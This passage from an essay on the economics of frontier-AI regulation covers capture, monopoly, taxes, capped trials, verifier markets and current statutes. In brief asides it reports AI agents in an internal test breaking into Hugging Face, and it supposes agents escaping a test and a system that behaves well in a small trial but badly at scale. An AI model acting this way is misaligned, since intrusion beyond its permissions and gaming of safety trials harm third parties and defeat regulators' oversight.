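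Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses, which would avoid much of this. The drawback, again, is that a small company with a dangerous model might escape the rules.

Olson's theory also predicts rules that are too weak. The people a safety rule protects are even more scattered than customers, and some are not yet born, while a developer knows exactly what the rule would cost it. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's global-affairs team grew from three people to 35 in 18 months. A team like that can lobby for rules that hurt rivals or against rules that protect the public, so evidence that companies lobby does not show which of these they are getting.

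The harm that capture could do depends on how competitive the market would otherwise be. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion and serving each 100 million users costs $1 billion. One company could serve 200 million people for $12 billion, while two would spend $22 billion. If AI works like this, an unregulated market would end in a monopoly anyway, and the government might have to control prices or offer a public alternative.

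Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a rival doesn't have to match the leader's spending. Developers of open models consistently produce systems about as good as the frontier was six months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. Data from users also matters less than it did, because developers now improve their models largely by training them on problems in artificial environments. Goldstein and Salib would therefore do nothing about market power for now, and add that a little of it can encourage innovation.

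If they are right, the market doesn't need price controls, and a safety rule that shut out fast followers would be expensive for customers. But when a lead lasts six months, every delay hurts a developer. Defenders of laissez-faire who rely on fierce competition to keep prices low can't ignore the pressure it puts on safety.

Thayer reverses the capture argument by blaming the power of today's social media companies on governments that regulated them too late. He writes as a conservative who thinks markets depend on rules, and he wants targeted ones on transparency, accountability and fair access. His comparison between AI and social media is better for harm to children than for monopoly. Social networks became entrenched largely because people wanted to be where their friends were, but a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when their friends use it too.

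### Rivals abroad

A national rule binds only the companies a government can reach. If American developers slow down, Chinese ones may take the lead, and an AI catastrophe would hurt Americans wherever it began. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lists Andreessen and Cowen among those who have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will just press ahead. Chinese open models are already popular, and a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* claims that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones.

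The objection is valid, but its strength depends on how much of its lead a country would lose by regulating. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if an American company builds the first very powerful AI and 20% if a Chinese company does. If the American company has a 70% chance of being first, the total risk is 13%. A rule that halves the American risk to 5% but lowers the company's chance of being first to 50% reduces the total to 12.5%. If that chance falls to 40%, the total rises to 14%. The rule reduces the total risk as long as the American company keeps at least a 47% chance of being first. This calculation leaves out other reasons to care who wins, such as military power.

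Many useful rules would do little or nothing to reduce the lead over China. Protecting models from theft makes it harder for a rival to catch up. Requiring chatbots to remind users to take breaks has no effect on the race, and a government can apply such consumer rules to foreign companies that sell in its market.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dismantling safety rules to stay ahead would make every country less secure. Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months lends this some support, because a lead that short may not be worth much added risk. Rival governments might also restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results on two companies could apply to the United States and China, and they mention proposals in which each side keeps to a slower pace because the other could sabotage its data centres. Enforcing an agreement through the threat of sabotage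 would be dangerous.

### Government as it actually works

A case for regulation has to show both that the market fails and that government would do better. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that his colleagues compared real markets with an ideal government, a mistake he called the nirvana approach. A fair comparison would be with regulation by officials who have limited knowledge, answer to politicians and have careers to protect.

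In the first invented example, suppose that a regulator requires $150 million of testing for every model. In 70% of cases the testing works and the regulator approves the model. In 20% it wrongly blocks a good model, before the developer has spent anything, and in 10% it accepts a test that costs the full amount and achieves nothing. The table shows the average value to society of each arrangement.

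| Chance of an accident without testing | No rule ($ million) | Perfect regulator ($ million) | Regulator that makes mistakes ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −240 | 362 | 214 |
| 1 in 300 | 387 | 487 | 365 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 606 | 606 | 417 |

If the chance of an accident is 1 in 300, the market fails, since a perfect regulator would improve on it by $100 million, but the real regulator would make matters worse. The real regulator's rule is worth having only if the chance is above about 1 in 275, compared with 1 in 500 for a perfect regulator. Adding the $300 million of research spillovers raises the real regulator's cutoff to about 1 in 220, because blocking a good model then loses more value. Government failure therefore raises the level of danger needed to justify a rule, but regulation can still be worthwhile above that level. Nobody has measured the error rates of an AI regulator,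 so the actual cutoff is unknown.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a government can correct them. It can approve a model next year that it wrongly blocked this year, but it can't undo a catastrophe. This favours caution about the worst risks. The case for caution is weaker for ordinary harms, because agencies are slow to change their rules. Dickinson describes how American rule-making has accumulated so many procedures that agencies often avoid updating rules. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that restrictions in advance are justified only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms, and that economic theory otherwise favours liability. Their conclusion is reasonable where developers can pay for the harm.

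Officials may also use their power over AI for purposes unrelated to externalities. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described one case to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic's contract with the American military barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that select and kill people without human intervention. After a review in autumn 2025, a senior official found the restrictions too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. When Anthropic refused to give way on those two points, the Pentagon went beyond cancelling the contract and declared the company's model a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies like China's Huawei. An agency that could license AI models would have another way to punish a developer for refusing its demands.

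But the department did this without any licensing law. Even if an AI bill is defeated, officials can still intervene in the industry through contracts, security powers and private pressure. In an article reposted in Instapundit's *James Pethokoukis*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute complains that an informal national-security review can already delay a model's release with little public explanation. He considers this risky for a wealthy developer and impossible for a start-up that builds open models. A published rule with a deadline and a right of appeal would address much of his complaint, and it would be easier to write before the next emergency.

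## How governments can correct the price: taxes, tests and audits

The simplest rule a government could publish is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm its activity does to other people, so that the company's own accounts show the full cost. In the first invented example, the tax would be $900 million for an untested release and $180 million for a tested one, equal to the expected loss each causes outsiders. The developer would then no longer profit from skipping the test.

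But the developer wouldn't release the tested model either. It would earn $142 million before tax but lose $38 million after tax, so the developer would cancel a model worth $362 million to society. Like full liability, the tax can deter releases that would benefit society, because part of the benefit goes to customers rather than the developer. Charging $720 million only for untested models would work better, because the developer would then test the model, release it and keep the $142 million.

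To set either charge, the government must know the chance of an accident, its cost and how much testing reduces the risk. Nobody knows these figures well, and developers will often disagree with officials about them.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), works out how this disagreement affects a tax. It models one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its model to everyone or run a trial on a limited group. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is, but it also does more harm. In the second period, everybody sees the results, and the developer sells to the whole population or withdraws the model.

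Let u be what the model is worth to each user, after subtracting any harm the user expects to suffer from it. Let h be the harm that each additional user is expected to do to every person. There are N people, and χ is 1 if the developer suffers the harm like everyone else and 0 if it doesn't. If no more can be learned, society gains from a release when

u > (N + χ) · h

while an unregulated developer releases the model when

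u > χ · h

The developer also uses its own, more optimistic estimate of h, which the regulator can't observe.

An invented example shows how each policy works. Buyers pay $2 billion a year for a model, its full value to them. If the model is harmful, it costs outsiders $20 billion a year when everyone uses it, and proportionally less when fewer people do. The developer itself loses nothing from this harm. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is harmful, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance. The chance that a trial reveals whether the model is harmful is the square root of the share of the public that takes part, so a trial on 16% of people has a 40% chance. Each period lasts a year, and the last two columns give the expected value to society over both periods.

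| Policy | Public using the model in year one | If the regulator is right ($ billion) | If the developer is right ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Developer pays for actual harm | 100% | −0.4 | 2.9 |
| Tax on the regulator's estimate of harm | 23% | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| Capped trial, then approval | 16% | 0.32 | 0.9 |

In the model, making the developer pay for actual harm works perfectly when the developer and the regulator agree on the risk and the developer can pay. It fails here because the developer expects to pay only $1 billion in the first year and so sells to everyone, while the regulator expects the bill to average $4 billion.

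A tax of $4 billion on a full release, and proportionally less on a trial, stops the developer from selling to everyone at once. But the developer is almost certain that a trial will clear its model, so it values the trial too highly and makes it too large. Raising the tax to about $4.4 billion would bring the trial down to the best size, 16%. The same tax would make a developer who shared the regulator's view run a trial on only 11%. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer believes. The regulator can't learn this by asking, because every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

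The paper's alternative has two stages. The regulator first decides whether an AI model is safe enough for immediate release or needs a trial, and sets the largest trial it will allow. It then uses the results to approve the AI model for everyone or order its withdrawal. In the paper's theoretical model, every developer wants at least as large a trial as the regulator does, so each runs the largest trial allowed and the regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes.

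### How far the two-stage result goes

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of this argument. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the developer's 5% is the better estimate, the capped trial leaves society $2 billion worse off than making the developer pay for actual harm would. They accept that making developers pay after the fact works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. The case for approval therefore depends on a reason to trust officials' estimates over developers', such as developers' financial interest in optimism.

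The tax also does almost as well as the cap in the example. In the paper, even a flat rate per user leads to the right decision on public release, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial model and take all the revenue from a harmful one. Only the size of the trial is wrong. A less conventional tax, which took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit, would match the cap completely. The more useful part of the proposal is therefore that it puts a limited trial before the decision on public release.

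Two extensions strengthen the case for approval. If developers can't pay more than they earn from a model, payments after the fact fail even when everyone agrees about the risk, but the two-stage policy still works. If users overlook harm to themselves, they pay too much for the model, which gives the developer even more reason to release it. The two-stage policy corrects this too.

The policy is less useful when a mistake is permanent. If the regulator can't reverse even the first release, then under the model's rule it allows that release only when the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm. A developer that plans to publish an open-weight model could still run a closed trial first, because it can end that trial but can't recall the copies that people download later.

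The model also assumes that there is only one developer, so no rival can gain from the delay, and that nobody can manipulate the results of the trial. An AI system that behaves well on a small scale and badly on a large one would pass the trial. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), also let the developer choose how innovative to make its system. Testing and approval then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because the developer could choose the wrong level of innovation before the regulator saw anything. Approval before release would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that broke into it were still in an internal test.

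Britain's financial regulator began allowing trials of this kind in 2015, letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have copied it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks before a wider release, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of a voluntary trial by a developer.

### Caps when damage rises steeply

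The American economist Martin Weitzman gave a different reason to prefer limits to taxes in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his model, the regulator knows how much damage an activity does but not what it costs companies to cut back. In the summary by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), a quantity limit is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, where the benefit is the damage that a restriction prevents.

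Suppose developers run AI agents without supervision, and a regulator expects 50 million agent-hours a day to be the best amount, because it thinks another million hours at that level would be worth $50,000 to developers and do $50,000 of damage. It can cap use at 50 million hours a day or set a tax of $50,000 per million hours. But it has underestimated the value to developers by $20,000 per million hours.

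If each extra million hours adds $4,000 to the damage done by the next million but lowers its value to developers by only $1,000, the true optimum is 54 million hours. Under the tax, developers run 70 million, which costs society $640,000 a day compared with the optimum. Under the cap they run 50 million, which costs $40,000. If the two slopes are the other way round, the optimum is still 54 million, but the tax leads to 55 million hours and a loss of only $2,500, while the cap still loses $40,000. With straight lines like these,

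loss from the tax / loss from the cap = (d / c)²

where d is how fast the damage from an extra unit rises and c is how fast its value to the developer falls.

A tax is therefore the better choice for harms that grow roughly in proportion to use, such as bad advice or small frauds. A limit is better for dangers that become much worse beyond some point, such as when a model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Setting a tax slightly too low could then be disastrous, while a slightly too strict limit would only delay some sales.

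A cap also needs a measurable quantity that tracks the danger. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe how quickly such a measure can fail. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered and update that definition, because amending a statute takes too long. This would give unelected officials more power, but Winter and Bullock think legislators can limit that power by keeping the agency's task narrow.

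### The price of computing power

Governments can also change the price of what developers buy. A tax on AI chips would make compute dearer, and a public data centre that rented out machines below cost would make it cheaper. Jensen and colleagues extend the safety-performance equations described earlier to a contest between developers, in which better performance gives a better chance of winning and a disaster hurts everyone. When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

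θ > α/β

Here θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the compute used for each. When compute becomes more expensive, developers use less of it for both. If θ is high, the fall in performance improves safety more than the fall in safety compute reduces it.

Making compute cheaper raises the risk of disaster under the same condition. Suppose two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81%. Let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose a subsidy leads the developers to double the compute they use for each purpose. The chance that neither causes a disaster then falls to 75% if θ is 2, but rises to 84% if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so a government that taxed or subsidized all compute wouldn't know whether it was raising or lowering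 the risk.

In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because that developer can be careful and still win easily. Smaller subsidies are riskier. When safety greatly reduces performance, helping a less productive developer catch up makes the race closer and both developers take less care, so it is better to help the more productive one. When safety reduces performance only slightly, helping the less productive one can be better.

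Subsidizing the most careful developer can also increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. Officials would have to judge how cautious each developer really was, and every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate.

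A compute subsidy also can't ensure that a developer uses the compute for safety, since the same machines can train a stronger model. A chip tax makes safety research more expensive too. Governments could avoid both problems by paying for safety work directly, for example with grants for published research or prizes for methods that other developers can use. This funding would address the underinvestment that arises when rivals share the benefits of research, though in Gan's model developers respond to safer technology by racing faster.

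### Licensed verifiers that compete

A capped trial is useful only if someone can judge its results. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed tests for AI. If industry writes the tests instead, private companies decide how much risk the public should accept. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate.

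They propose a regulatory market, an idea they first released in December 2019 in a preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. Private verifiers develop tests and rules to achieve that outcome, and the government licenses those whose methods work.
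3. Every developer must hire a licensed verifier. As long as it meets that verifier's requirements, it complies with the law.
4. The government monitors the verifiers and suspends or removes the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcome.

The verifiers compete for customers, unlike FINRA, which has a monopoly over American stockbrokers. Hadfield (2026) says in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that competition would attract private money and talent to invent better tests, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Developers would prefer a verifier that achieved the required outcome at a lower cost.

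Developers would also prefer a lenient verifier. Hadfield replies that a verifier's sales drop to zero if it loses its licence, and that rival verifiers have a reason to report it. Suppose a licence is worth $200 million in future profits, and passing an unsafe model keeps a customer worth $30 million. Leniency is then profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 15%. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would provide a large part of a verifier's income, and the temptation to be lenient would be strong.

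The government could catch a lenient verifier more easily when the harm is frequent. For self-driving cars, Hadfield suggests requiring a lower accident rate than human drivers have, and officials could check this within months. They couldn't check a limit on catastrophes this way. If the law allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year and a lenient verifier approved models with a 1 in 100 chance, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Officials would have to inspect the verifier's methods instead, which takes much of the technical skill that the scheme is supposed to let them do without.

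Clark and Hadfield themselves treat the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about mixing public and private oversight. The rating agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. Clark and Hadfield find more hopeful lessons in the private bodies that certify medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for lawyers.

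*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how to make verifiers more honest. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

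If the government assigns verifiers, developers lose the choice that Hadfield relies on to encourage better and cheaper tests. As a compromise, developers could choose their verifier for ordinary harms, where poor checking soon becomes obvious, and the government could assign one for harms that might be irreversible.

### Building the capacity to regulate

All of these instruments require officials who understand frontier models. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire and equip those officials now but postpone most detailed rules until governments know more, a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, and that a competent agency takes years to build.

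The first step would be to collect information. Developers would publish what they can safely reveal and report more sensitive facts to the government in confidence. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They would then have the government add independent audits, protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and much higher pay for technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British budget far too small.

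Hadfield would add a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially disclose how they trained each model, how they tested it and what dangers they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's sale by suspending its registration. She also wants AI agents to carry a registered identity that victims could trace to a person or company. This would help more with agents that developers release on purpose than with agents that escape from a test, since escaped agents might have no registered identity.

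Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on this preparation, because even a 5% chance of a benefit would justify the cost. That goes too far, since the money could also pay for other precautions. But the sums are small compared with the possible harm. An agency that costs $500 million a year would be worth the money if it lowered the yearly chance of a $90 billion accident by about 0.6 percentage points.

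Waiting to write rules is harder to defend because it works only if dangers become visible in time to act, and the first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself. Winter and Bullock mention a partial answer, the if-then rule, which takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a legislature could require a capped trial for any model that passes a particular test of hacking ability. The rule would impose no burden until a model reached that level, and legislators would not have to draft it during an emergency.

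They also worry that governments could misuse this capacity, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has a replacement. In 2025, the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### What the statutes charge

The laws passed so far mostly resemble Winter and Bullock's first step. New York's RAISE Act and California's 2025 law, SB 53, mainly require developers to publish information. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and its code of practice asks developers for more detailed reports, some of which go to the regulator. The table compares the maximum fines for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

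| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | 10 to 30 minutes |
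| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |

Only the European fine is large enough to change a decision like the one in the first invented example, where skipping the test raised the developer's profit by $118 million. A fine of $1.5 billion would deter the developer if it expected at least an 8% chance of having to pay. New York's fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, so the state would need to prove about 40 of them to take away the same profit. The two state laws can still influence developers by letting customers, journalists and courts see what the developers promised and what went wrong.

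These fines penalize disobedience rather than harm, so none of them is a Pigouvian tax. The maximum is the same whether the violation leads to a minor breach or a $90 billion accident, and a developer that follows every rule and still causes harm pays no fine. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which would cost far more than a fine for a successful product. This power resembles the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, though developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

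Illinois has added a duty to undergo audits, the step that Winter and Bullock would take once reporting rules are in place. The developer must pay for an audit regardless of how much harm its models do. To deter developers from skipping the audit, the fine must be larger than the cost of a thorough audit and of fixing what the auditor finds. A fine as small as New York's might be too small. The audit report could matter more than the fine, because if the developer ignored a weakness the auditor had warned of, a victim could use the warning as evidence of negligence.

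Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address those who certify and audit AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The incentive is reduced liability rather than a fine. This would matter most to developers that expect to be sued, and if a lenient body issued the certificate, victims could lose their claim even though certification hadn't made the product safer. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. That would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't change who chooses or pays them.

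Enforcement has been limited so far. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. As of early December, no regulator seems to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under any of these statutes. In its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, California is asking a court to order changes at the company, and those changes could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.
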